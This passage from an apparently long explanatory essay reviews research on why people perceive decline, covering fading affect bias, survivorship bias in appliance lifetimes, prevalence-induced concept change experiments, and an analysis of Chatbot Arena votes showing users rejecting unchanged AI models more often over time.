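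Some of the results fit the mechanism less well. Robertson and colleagues expected words expressing anger and fear to attract clicks, but fear words reduced clicks and anger words had no detectable effect. Words expressing sadness did attract clicks. Moral words reduced clicks and weakened the effect of negative words, which fits poorly with a theory about why people see moral decline in particular. The site's headlines also contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% of all words versus 2.62%). *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites similar findings from elsewhere, including a general tendency towards positive language and more positive than negative posts on Twitter.

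So the evidence that people prefer bad news is stronger than the evidence that most of the news they see is bad. The calculation above suggests that this matters less than it might seem, because people who see a balanced mix can still perceive a decline if bad memories fade faster than good ones. The explanation then depends more on memory.

### Whether the sting fades faster

Walker, Skowronski and Thompson reviewed the early research in *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* and gave two reasons why people's recollections lean positive. People find more of the events in their lives pleasant than unpleasant, and unpleasant feelings fade faster than pleasant ones. Psychologists call this uneven fading the fading affect bias ("affect" means emotional feeling).

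Diaries are a good way to study this because they record feelings before memory can alter them. *Painting with Broad Strokes* describes a 1997 study in which participants kept diaries for three months and rated how pleasant each event was. At the end, they rated the events again, along with how well they remembered them. They remembered the pleasant ones slightly better.

A much larger study, *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes* (Hoehne and Zimprich, 2025), relied on memory alone. It asked 2,163 adults aged 18 to 98 to recall up to three happy and three unhappy events, all more than a year old, and to rate how strongly they had felt about each one at the time and how strongly they felt now.

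| Feeling now, compared with then | Happy events | Unhappy events |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Weaker | 14.8% | 39.7% |
| Stronger | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| Reversed | 2.2% | 10.0% |

Unhappy feelings were more than twice as likely as happy ones to have weakened, and more than four times as likely to have turned into their opposite. But many stayed just as strong, and some grew stronger.

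The "then" ratings in this design come from the same memories whose reliability is in doubt, so people who exaggerate how bad they once felt will seem to have recovered more than they did. Hoehne and Zimprich reply that a diary study that checked for this found that people's later ratings understated the bias. Participants might also be reporting what they believe time does to feelings in general. *Time heals all wounds?* makes that unlikely, because people expect negative feelings to outlast positive ones, the reverse of what the memory studies find.

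The fading affect bias appears within twelve hours of an event, stays constant for three months and then grows, according to *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*, a 2026 paper that summarises earlier work. Walker, Yancu and Skowronski (2014) found in three studies, one of them based on diaries, that the bias is weaker in anxious people (*Trait anxiety reduces affective fading for both positive and negative autobiographical memories*). This suggests a further test of Mastroianni and Gilbert's mechanism. If uneven fading causes the illusion, anxious people should see less moral decline than calm people who follow the same news.

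Memories of ordinary pleasures can improve within days. In *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997) followed people through a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving vacation and a three-week bicycle tour of California. In all three cases, people expected to enjoy the event more than they did, and later remembered enjoying it more than they had. During the event they had more negative thoughts, apparently because of distractions and disappointments, but within days of its end their evaluations were much more positive. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "rosy view". The same effect could make last year's bread seem uniformly good to a customer, who notices what is annoying about today's loaf but has forgotten the small faults of earlier ones.

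All this evidence is about events in people's own lives, but the mechanism has to explain beliefs about strangers. A person may get over a failed romance much faster than a news report about a cruel crime, or may never have felt much about the report. Robertson and colleagues also cite studies in which people were more likely to remember negative news than other news. If people remember old scandals better than old kindnesses, the past should look bad to them too.

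The findings could both be true if people remember the scandal but no longer feel angry about it. Mastroianni and Gilbert include this loss of emotional impact in their account. A direct test would record how people feel about strangers' conduct in the news and ask them again years later. Until someone does that, there is good evidence that bad feelings fade faster than good ones in personal memories, and it is plausible that the same happens with other memories.

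### Longing for the past and believing it was better

Nostalgia is a fond and often slightly sad longing for one's past. It is easy to confuse with the belief that things used to be better, but only the belief can be true or false. A woman may miss her grandmother's kitchen while knowing that it was cold and that the oven burned everything. Her neighbour may believe, perhaps correctly, that the town's river was cleaner in 1950 without missing anything about that time.

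The distinction matters to anyone who receives complaints. Telling the woman that modern ovens are better would not address her complaint, since she never denied it. Dismissing the neighbour as sentimental would leave the river untested.

Nostalgia probably contributes to beliefs about decline, because fond memories are unreliable evidence about the past. But it cannot fully explain these beliefs. In the studies of birth and moral decline, participants rated people living forty years before the participants were born well above people today, although they had no memories of that time.

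### When the observer has changed

People also change in ways unrelated to fading memories. Richard Eibach, Lisa Libby and Thomas Gilovich argued in *When Change in the Self Is Mistaken for Change in the World* (2003) that people who overlook such changes tend to attribute them to the world. A man whose eyesight is going may complain that publishers print books in smaller type. A new mother who starts to notice fast cars and broken glass on her street may conclude that the neighbourhood has become dangerous.

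Parenthood has no such clear effect on whether people see moral decline. It made no detectable difference in Mastroianni and Gilbert's nationally representative sample, and among the 283 people who rated their personal worlds, those without children saw more decline. Clearer Thinking reports that parents saw more decline, but its coefficient has the same sign as the one Mastroianni and Gilbert interpreted as showing the opposite.

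Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, asked Americans how today's children compared with children when the participants were young. In a sample of 1,824 adults, most thought children had become less respectful of their elders, and those who scored high on a measure of authoritarianism thought so most strongly. In another sample of 1,500, people thought children enjoyed reading less than they used to. This belief was stronger among the well read, as measured by how many authors' names they recognised.

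By contrast, a small sample of 134 people saw no change on average in children's intelligence, but those with larger vocabularies thought that children were getting less intelligent. They were probably wrong, because intelligence scores in the United States have risen over the decades. People saw decline mainly in the qualities they had themselves. Authoritarian participants were no more likely than others to think children were getting less intelligent, and conservative participants were no more likely to think children had stopped enjoying books.

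Protzko and Schooler suggest two reasons why children seem to be getting worse. People who excel at something notice when others do not, and they assume that children in the past were much like they themselves are now. Someone who loves books at fifty remembers a childhood full of readers, so an ordinary ten-year-old seems to fall short. By the same reasoning, a customer who takes up baking will notice faults in the local bakery's bread and may believe that earlier customers knew as much about bread and were satisfied with it.

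Bookish children may have had bookish friends, in which case the memories could be accurate but unrepresentative. To check, the researchers repeated the reading study and asked participants about their childhood friends. People who said they currently enjoyed reading remembered their friends as enjoying it too. But after the researchers controlled for this stated enjoyment, people with higher scores on the author test remembered their friends as enjoying reading less. The memories matched participants' opinions of themselves rather than their measured reading, which fits biased memory better than an unusual set of friends.

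Protzko and Schooler then tried to change the memories. They randomly assigned 1,500 participants to be told that they had scored in the top or the bottom 15% of the population on the author test. Those given the bad result thought themselves less well read and remembered enjoying reading less as children, and that memory led them to judge today's children slightly less harshly. The effect was tiny, with a coefficient of 0.009 and a *p*-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The feedback had no other detectable effect on judgments of children. Protzko and Schooler concede that other mechanisms must be at work and that they cannot rule out real declines. Their experiment shows that people's self-image can influence their beliefs about the past, but not that it explains much of the complaint about young people.

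*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* found that older people were harsher than younger ones about young people's work ethic, self-sufficiency, morals and thrift, among other traits. Intelligence was the only one of the study's ten traits with no statistically reliable difference. Older people may be harsher simply because they are looking back over more years, as they were when Mastroianni and Gilbert asked about morals.

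### Old things that are still here

People with accurate memories and steady standards can still wrongly perceive a decline in quality if the evidence they see is skewed. Old washing machines that still work remain in people's homes, while those that broke early were scrapped decades ago. Suppose that 90 of every 100 machines have always failed within 25 years. Anyone who looks today at the machines sold 25 years ago sees only the ten that survived. Someone who compares those ten with a five-year-old machine that has just broken could easily conclude that manufacturers no longer build things to last. This error is called survivorship bias, and it can just as easily affect opinions about old houses and old songs.

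To avoid this bias, a researcher has to count the machines that failed as well as those that survived. *Long‐term lifetime trends of large appliances since the introduction in Norwegian households* (Krych and Pettersen, 2025) does this with sales and ownership data going back to when each appliance first entered Norwegian homes. The method, dynamic material flow analysis, works out how many machines were discarded from how many were bought and how many are owned. If households always own a million washing machines and buy 100,000 new ones each year, then 100,000 old ones must leave each year, and the average machine stays in use for ten years. The method doesn't rely on people remembering when they bought a machine, and it counts one that broke in its second year as much as one that ran for forty.

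The results support part of the popular belief. Washing machines and ovens did come to last less long, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Are lifetimes of big appliances really shrinking?* (2025), a report from Krych's university. ServiceMag's *Washing Machine Lifespans Have Dropped 45%*, an article for the repair trade, lists refrigerators and dishwashers among the appliances that kept their long lifespans. Owners who think washing machines used to last longer are therefore right, at least in Norway, but those who think the same of refrigerators have probably been misled by the old ones that survived.

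Norwegian SciTech News reports that consumer preferences are a more probable cause of shorter appliance lives than planned obsolescence, the common explanation that manufacturers design products to fail early so that customers must buy again. The records measure how long a household keeps an appliance, so replacing a working oven with a better-looking one shortens the average just as replacing a broken one does. A shorter average therefore doesn't prove that appliances are made worse. ServiceMag advises repairers that a seven-year-old washing machine with a failed drum bearing is often worth fixing if it is otherwise sound, so households probably discard some machines sooner than they need to.

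Appliance lifetimes have not kept falling everywhere. According to the European Environment Agency, large household appliances lasted twelve and a half years on average in 2023, eleven months longer than in 2019. These figures cover only four years and combine different appliances, so they can't refute a decades-long decline in one country. But they make it hard to defend the general complaint that appliances last less long every year.

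The old washing machines still running are the ones that lasted, so people would have formed the same opinion whether or not washing machines had changed. The old machine in the basement was never good evidence for that opinion, and its owner was right partly by luck.

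## Why judges find new faults when old ones become rare

When clear examples of a problem become rare, people tend to start counting milder cases too. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change, where prevalence means the share of items that belong to a category. Because of it, people can miss an improvement that is in plain view, even one they brought about themselves.

### Dots, faces and research proposals

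Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported seven experiments on Harvard students in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each one was blue. The dots came in 100 shades from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards.

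The first group judged each shade the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

The sixth experiment replaced the dots with computer-generated faces, which ranged in 60 steps from not very threatening to very threatening. When threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral ones as threats. In the seventh, students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected short research proposals, which other people had already rated. As unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction.

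| Experiment | Students | Trials | What changed | Effect, compared with a group for whom nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1,000 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 12.50 |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 | The same, with a warning | 21.74 |
| 3 | 91 | 800 | The same, with no warning | 21.98 |
| | | | The same, with a request to be consistent | 27.84 |
| | | | The same, with the request and a cash prize | 15.34 |
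| 4 | 37 | 800 | Blue dots fell gradually | 15.92 |
| | | | Blue dots fell all at once | 15.26 |
| 5 | 22 | 1,000 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | −8.13 |
| 6 | 48 | 800 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 4.84 |
| 7 | 84 | 240 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 5.10 |

The effects are coefficients from a statistical model that measure how much the link between an item's position on the scale and the student's answer changed over the trials. All are statistically significant, but they don't translate directly into a number of extra dots, and the coefficients for dots, faces and proposals are not on a common scale.

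Warnings did not prevent the effect. In the second experiment, the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become less common, and the students' idea of blue still widened. In the third, they told some students to respond the same way if they saw a dot again, but the coefficient measuring the effect was larger for these students than for those without the instruction. Another group got the same instruction and a chance at a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. Their coefficient was about 30% smaller than that of the students with no instruction, so the bonus helped, but most of the effect remained. The prize was a weak incentive because most participants could not win it, and a larger one might have worked better.

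The samples were small and came from students at one university, but the researchers finished recruiting before they analysed any data. This makes it less likely that they stopped when the results happened to suit them.

### A reviewer who sees no progress

Suppose the faults in a system are spread evenly in severity from 0 to 10, and a reviewer flags those above 8, which is 20% of them. Engineers then improve the system so that severity runs evenly from 0 to 8. If the reviewer keeps the threshold at 8, they now flag nothing. If they keep flagging the worst 20%, their threshold drops to 6.4 and they report no progress, even though the average severity has fallen from 5 to 4 for all faults and from 9 to 7.2 for flagged ones.

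On its own, this leads the reviewer to report no change rather than a decline. But faults between 6.4 and 8 made up 16% of the total before the improvement, and the reviewer passed every one. The reviewer now counts them as faults, finds nothing like them in the old reports, and may sincerely conclude that the system has developed a new kind of problem.

The same habit can hide an actual decline. If severity later spreads back out to 10, the reviewer's cut-off returns to 8 and the share of faults flagged stays at 20%. Similarly, when blue dots became more common in the fifth experiment, students stopped calling some of them blue. An inspector who sees more and more bad loaves may therefore come to accept loaves that would once have failed.

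Real judges are probably less extreme than this reviewer. In the dot experiments, answers changed for intermediate shades but hardly at all for the purest blues and purples. Very blue dots also still appeared occasionally, whereas the worst faults in the example have disappeared completely.

### What moves the boundary

Levari and colleagues described the effect as a change in the concept itself, in which a person's idea of "blue" expands to include more shades. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* provides some support for this and replicated the colour result in two experiments. People also judged how similar colours looked, without any mention of categories. Their judgments differed depending on whether 50% or 90% of the colours came from one category, so the mix of colours affected more than people's choice of label.

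Another explanation is that people judge each item against those they have seen recently. In range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s, a judgment combines an item's position between the lowest and highest values seen with its rank among the other items. Suppose the reviewer remembers that severity once reached 10, weights the two parts equally, and flags any fault that scores above 0.8. After the improvement, a fault of severity *x* scores *x*/10 for range and *x*/8 for rank, and the average exceeds 0.8 when *x* is above about 7.1. The reviewer then flags 11% of faults and sees only part of the progress. Once the reviewer has forgotten the old extremes, both parts become *x*/8 and the cut-off falls to 6.4.

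Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari tested the theory in 2022 by extending the range of the category that was becoming rare, so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position. This reduced or eliminated the effect. They add that it is still unclear whether the shift lasts or depends on what the person has just seen.

Modelling of the 2018 experiments suggests that the items and answers just before each answer bias it, even when prevalence is stable, and that the strength of this bias predicts how far the boundary moves. Someone who has pressed "not blue" many times in a row may also suspect that they have become too strict and say "blue" more often to compensate.

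These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different remedies. If recent items set the standard, the reviewer should regularly see some severe faults from before the improvement. If the reviewer is compensating for a run of "no fault" verdicts, knowing that faults have become rare would help more.

### Feedback reverses the effect

Research had long found the opposite, that people more often miss what they are searching for when it is rare. In a simulated airport baggage check, people missed a far larger share of guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in 50%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the results depended on whether people were told if their answers were right.

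An online repeat of the dot task analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and both times the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Without feedback, people called more dots blue once blue became rare, as in the 2018 experiments, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue, even among some of the bluest. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the feedback had changed how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

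Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what people can see of their own performance. People without feedback can notice only that they are saying yes less often, while people with feedback can also see their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches every real fault and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If 500 of 1,000 items have real faults, the reviewer makes 25 wrong flags, about 5% of all flags. If only 60 items have real faults, the reviewer makes 47 wrong flags, about 44% of all flags. The reviewer is just as good at telling faults from non-faults, but will probably feel careless and become more cautious.

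This result is also evidence that range and frequency are not a complete explanation, because people saw the same mix of colours with and without feedback, yet their answers moved in opposite directions.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets when targets were rare. Without it, 98 participants missed about as many as before but reported more targets that were not there. The results were less clear for medical images. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that feedback again made people more cautious when disease was rare. Without feedback, the widening of what they counted as disease was weak and not statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues also cite work in which fingerprint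 examiners became more cautious with feedback and showed neither effect without it.

Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare. The network missed 39% of the items in the rare category, but almost all the items it placed there were correct. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce concept change. However, the network learned from correct labels, so it is most comparable to the participants who received feedback, who also became more cautious.

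Feedback can replace false alarms with missed targets, which is worse if the targets are tumours. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, does not recommend feedback as a remedy for missing rare fakes. It adds that constant feedback is impossible in real security work, because if the right answer were already known, nobody would need a human screener.

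Adding more judges may not solve the problem either, because a majority vote will miss any target that most of them miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed 51.1% of targets on average in one set of tests where only 10% of items were targets. Collecting more judgments per item reduced errors in almost every other condition but did not reduce misses in this one.

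Lyu and colleagues suggest adding a few control cases, whose correct answers are known, to an expert's normal work. The expert would get immediate feedback on these cases, and a supervisor could see whether the expert's standard was changing. However, this would add work, and evidence is lacking on how well occasional feedback works.

The order of the tasks also mattered. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 48 people sorted rounded and bumpy shapes, and those who started with feedback showed no concept change when it stopped. Training with feedback may therefore protect a judge from concept change for a while, although the people in this experiment stayed cautious afterwards and missed some clear targets.

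### How well the finding has held up

The results for colours and simple shapes have replicated well, but the evidence on social judgments is weaker. A 2022 study of 419 young women found that as thin bodies became more common on screen, participants more often judged average-sized bodies to be overweight. When Clearer Thinking repeated the study with 201 women in 2024, the coefficient for this effect fell from 3.85 to 0.53 and was no longer statistically significant.

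Clearer Thinking blames the design, which it had copied from the original study. The dividing line between "thin" and "overweight" pictures was a body mass index of 19.79, well inside the healthy range, so the pictures that people disagreed about were in the group that became rare and seldom appeared late in the task. One such picture, with an index of 23.35, appeared 80 times among the 42,600 images that the original study showed in the last 200 trials of the changing condition. Participants in that condition judged it overweight 25% of the time, compared with 10% where the mix stayed the same. In the replication the figures were 16% and 11%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the 25% is based on only 80 judgments. Neither study is a strong test of whether the effect applies to bodies.

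The effect also varies with who is judging and what they are judging. Albrecht and Spektor note that it seems to appear in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which is hard to explain if it depends only on the mix of items. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite evidence that older adults are less susceptible. In their own study of 81 people sorting cartoon characters, those who were more confident before the targets became rare made fewer false alarms afterwards. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so it may not be the cause.

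FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate for replication on its *Prevalence-induced concept change* page and asks for collaborators. Repeating the experiments with faces and research proposals would be especially useful, because they are closest to the judgments that people make at work.

The finding is even harder to extend from an hour in a laboratory to decades of social change. Levari and colleagues point out that a 1960 dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while the word can now cover a lack of eye contact. Psychologists call the widening of such words concept creep. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed results on whether words such as "trauma" and "anxiety" have come to describe milder experiences. When a word has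 widened, one possible reason is that what it describes became rarer. Another is that people learned that milder acts do more harm than they thought.

### When a wider category is a mistake

Levari and colleagues give examples of when a concept should widen and when it should not, but they take no position on whether wider social concepts are good or bad. A shopper who finds no yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe, because the task is to choose among the bananas available. A police officer who sees little violence should not start to treat jaywalking as assault, and a radiologist should not find tumours in healthy people just because few patients have cancer that week.

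Whether it makes sense to flag faults above 6.4 depends on the purpose of the verdict. It is sensible if the reviewer is choosing what engineers should repair next, because a fault of severity 7 does as much harm as it did before, and fixing it may now be the best use of their time. The same list is misleading if a manager counts its entries each month to see whether the system is improving. It is also unfair if each flag leads to a penalty, since two teams could be treated differently for the same fault.

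People can also raise a standard on purpose. A hospital that has eliminated its most serious medication errors may start investigating minor ones, which will increase the number of reported errors. The hospital should record the date and the new definition, so that nobody later mistakes the increase for a decline in care. In the experiments, by contrast, students' standards changed even when they were trying to keep them constant.

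Gilbert said in a university release published by Medical Xpress (2018) that for people whose job is to reduce a problem, "it isn't always easy to tell when their work is done". He thought institutions might need safeguards, because awareness of the effect does not prevent it. The reviewer's employer could start by keeping two records, one of faults above 8 and one of the worst fifth. After the improvement, the first falls from 20% to zero, showing the progress, and the engineers can use the second to choose what to fix next. This works only if the severity scores hold steady. If the reviewer starts to score a 7 as a 9, both records will be wrong.

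## Unchanged AI models judged more harshly each month

The students who sorted dots and faces worked for only about an hour, which is too short to show whether standards also move over months. Testing that requires people to judge the same unchanged things repeatedly without knowing which one they are judging. Chatbot Arena, a public website, happened to collect such judgments. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes cast there between May 2023 and August 2024 on AI models whose versions were fixed, and found that visitors rejected those models more and more often.

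### What a vote records

A visitor to the site types any question or request and receives answers from two AI models side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting with one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, one is for a tie, and the last, "both are bad", is for rejecting both answers. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site in those years, chose the pairs and turned the votes into a public ranking. *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, presents the site as a way to evaluate models by human preference.

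Visitors compare the two answers with each other when they vote for A, but judge both against a standard when they vote "both are bad". Suppose that standard is 50 out of 100. Answers worth 42 and 48 get "both are bad", while answers worth 42 and 61 get a vote for the second. If the standard rises to 65, the second pair also gets "both are bad", although the visitor would still pick the answer worth 61 if forced to choose.

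LMSYS added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, so the analysis starts on 1 May. From then until the public log ends on 14 August 2024, 17.0% of all votes were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties.

### Which models counted as unchanged

Companies often replace the model behind a product name without changing the name, so Chen and colleagues kept only those of the log's 129 models whose versions could not change. These included 33 dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0613, which vendors publish as fixed versions. The other 73 were open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters as a fixed file that anyone can run. They excluded 23 names that could point to a changing model, including undated names such as gemini-pro, consumer chatbots, and models that search the web. The remaining 106 models appeared in 2,231 different pairs and account for 70% of the votes.

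The excluded names are the kind most people meet in consumer products. The study measured how verdicts on fixed models changed, so it cannot show that a complaint about one of the excluded products was mistaken.

The analysis compares votes on the same pair of models at different times, because the site kept adding better models and retiring weaker ones. A made-up example with two pairs shows why this matters.

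| | Weak pair rejected | Strong pair rejected | Votes that go to the strong pair | Rejected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 30% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Later month, same standard | 30% | 10% | 90% | 12% |
| Later month, harsher voters | 38% | 18% | 90% | 20% |

In the last row, voters reject each pair more often than before by eight points, yet the overall share is the same as in the first month. Only a comparison within each pair reveals the change. In the regression that Chen and colleagues use, each pair has its own baseline, *α*, and all pairs share one monthly trend, *β*:

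share of "both are bad" = *α* (for the pair) + *β* × months since May 2023

The baseline absorbs how good the two models are, so *β* reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time.

### The rise, and how large it was

The rejection rate averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The standard error was 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1 points. This standard error allows for events that might sway every vote in a particular week, such as a fault on the site. Without that allowance, it would have been less than half as large.

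The simplest evidence is a direct comparison of the same pairs of models in two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each period. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. These pairs included gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, one of the strongest match-ups of 2023, as well as pairs of small open models. If each pair's share had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all fourteen rising would be about one in 16,000. The true chance is higher because the pairs shared voters and weeks, but the consistent rise is still unlikely to be an accident.

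The size of the rise over the whole period is less certain than its direction. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and the typical vote went to a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the fifteen-month trend combines many short, overlapping records. Estimated separately for each month, rejections of the same pair were 6.5 points above their May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. That is less than the 25.7 points implied by a straight-line rise of 1.71 points a month, partly because the straight line gives most weight to 2024, when the rise was steeper. Chen and colleagues also report an annual rate of about 21 points based on the straight line, while the monthly estimates imply about 14.

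### Whether voters could still pick the better answer

Rejections might have risen because voters had grown careless and clicked "both are bad" to finish quickly. In that case, they would also have become worse at choosing between answers, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner would have fallen towards 50%.

Chen and colleagues used Bradley–Terry ratings to decide which model of a pair was stronger. Each rating is a single score calculated from a model's wins and losses against all opponents. The higher-rated model won 66.7% of the votes that picked a winner. That share had a monthly trend of 0.00 points between January and August 2024, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the change over the whole period. Over the same months, rejections rose by about 14 points and ties did not change, so the extra rejections came from votes that would earlier have named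 a winner.

The claim that relative verdicts held steady is well supported only from late 2023. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The early fall may mean little, because few people voted in those months, and only on a small set of models.

In the 2024 votes, people chose the stronger model as often as before but were less willing to accept either answer. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, wrongly reported that voters had stopped telling better answers from worse ones.

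*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the same log, shows that rating each model with a single score gives the wrong odds for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This matters little here, because Chen and colleagues use the ratings mainly to decide which model of a pair is stronger, and the correction that Bakshi and colleagues propose barely changes the ranking.

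The site's ranking can be unreliable even when relative verdicts are steady. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing two votes out of 57,477. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes companies that privately tested several variants of a model and could withdraw scores they disliked. Both problems affect which model ranks first at a given moment, but neither explains why voters would reject the same two fixed models more often each month.

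### Who became harsher

The average verdict can also change because the voters change. Research on online reviews has usually explained falling ratings this way. Chen and colleagues could test this explanation because each voter has an identifier in the log.

| Comparison, always within the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points per month | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 1.71 | 1,260,967 |
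| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 365,074 |
| The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 | 11,642 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by date of arrival | 1.25 | 344,524 |

If changes in who voted explained the whole effect, the second and third rows would be near zero. The third row is the strictest test, but it includes only 1,292 voters and has a standard error of 0.68, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.5 points.

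First-time voters also became harsher. A first recorded vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair of models in May 2023, about two thirds of the rise among all voters. Experience on the site also contributed, since people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points harsher than others in the same month. But most of the change seems to have happened before people reached the site.

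Both findings are somewhat weaker because LMSYS derived the identifiers from network addresses. Colleagues in an office can share an address, and one person can have different addresses at home and at work. Some apparent newcomers were therefore probably regular visitors on a new connection. If so, the figure for newcomers partly reflects the same voters becoming harsher, though the rise itself would remain.

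### Prompts, answers and the website

A fixed pair of models can do worse even if voters' standards stay the same. People may ask harder questions as they learn what AI can do, the company may run the same model with different settings, or the site may redesign its page. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on parts of the data where each explanation should matter less. The last column below shows each rise divided by the average rejection rate for the same votes.

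| Votes included | Average rejection rate | Rise per month | Rise as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 | 10% |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 14.7% | 1.30 | 9% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 13.0% | 1.41 | 11% |
| Open-weight models only | 23.2% | 2.12 | 9% |
| Models with steady answer length | 11.9% | 1.16 | 10% |
| Pairs judged over at least six months | 12.4% | 1.10 | 9% |

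Some of these rises are clearly smaller than the main estimate, but they occur where voters rejected fewer answers to begin with. In every row, the rejection rate rose each month by about a tenth of its average, so the smaller rises give little reason to think that prompts or settings explain part of the main estimate.

LMSYS later used a language model to label every prompt for seven features of difficulty, such as complexity and the need for domain knowledge, with the same written criteria for 2023 and 2024. Controlling for these labels, the language of the prompt, and whether it involved code or mathematics lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63. The trend was also positive in each of the seven most common languages.

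The log contains no prompt text, so prompts labeled "complex" could have become much harder without this check detecting it. Chen and colleagues estimate how strongly such hidden differences would have to operate. Their headline estimate is that hidden features would need 36 times the influence of the measured ones, but this assumes that a perfect description of the prompts would explain hardly more of the variation in votes than the labels do. The labels and the other recorded features of the conversation explain 2% of that variation. If a perfect description explained 10%, hidden features would need only 2.7 times the influence, which is still demanding but much easier to meet. The most direct check, on prompts that many visitors submitted, gives a similar trend of 1.61, but with a standard error of 0.96 it is too imprecise to be conclusive.

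Changes in how a company runs a model often alter the length of its answers, which the log records. Of the 40 fixed models with enough data, only eight kept a steady length. Answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month, for example, and those from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0%. Either the prompts or the settings must have changed for many supposedly fixed models. The rise among the eight steady models is reassuring, but they received only 42,103 votes, and a company could change a model's settings without changing the length of its answers.

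The public history of the website's software records 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them large. Rejections moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the large changes, and by the same amount at 36 ordinary dates chosen for comparison. Between changes, rejections kept rising, by an estimated 2.61 points a month when the period is divided only at the large changes and 1.03 when it is divided at all 56. The redesigns do not explain the trend, but they add to the uncertainty about its exact size.

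### What other models' pairs predict

Of the eighteen fixed models with at least 10,000 votes spread over four months or more, seventeen showed a statistically significant rise in rejections. A company that watched only its own model's figures would nearly always have concluded that the model had become worse.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the rise was specific to individual models. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters had become in each month using only pairs that excluded it, then subtracted that amount from the model's rejection rate. Suppose a model's rejection rate goes from 12% in February to 20% in July, while voters reject pairs of other, unchanged models seven points more often over the same period. That leaves only one point of the model's rise to explain.

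Across the eighteen models, the subtraction cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend. The method works because it judges a suspect model alongside others known not to have changed. The models it judged here were not used to make the estimate.

The result shows that nearly all the models shared the drift, but not that voters caused it. If everyone had started asking harder questions, rejections would have risen for all the models together, and the same subtraction would have removed that rise too. The evidence that the voters changed comes from the checks on prompts, settings and the website. The subtraction is useful in practice because it lets someone who runs a model remove a shared drift without knowing its cause.

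### Far better models and as many rejections as before

Over the same period, the models on the site improved a lot. The average rating of the models that visitors saw rose by about 245 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. In August 2024, four fifths of model appearances were by models rated higher than any on the site in May 2023.

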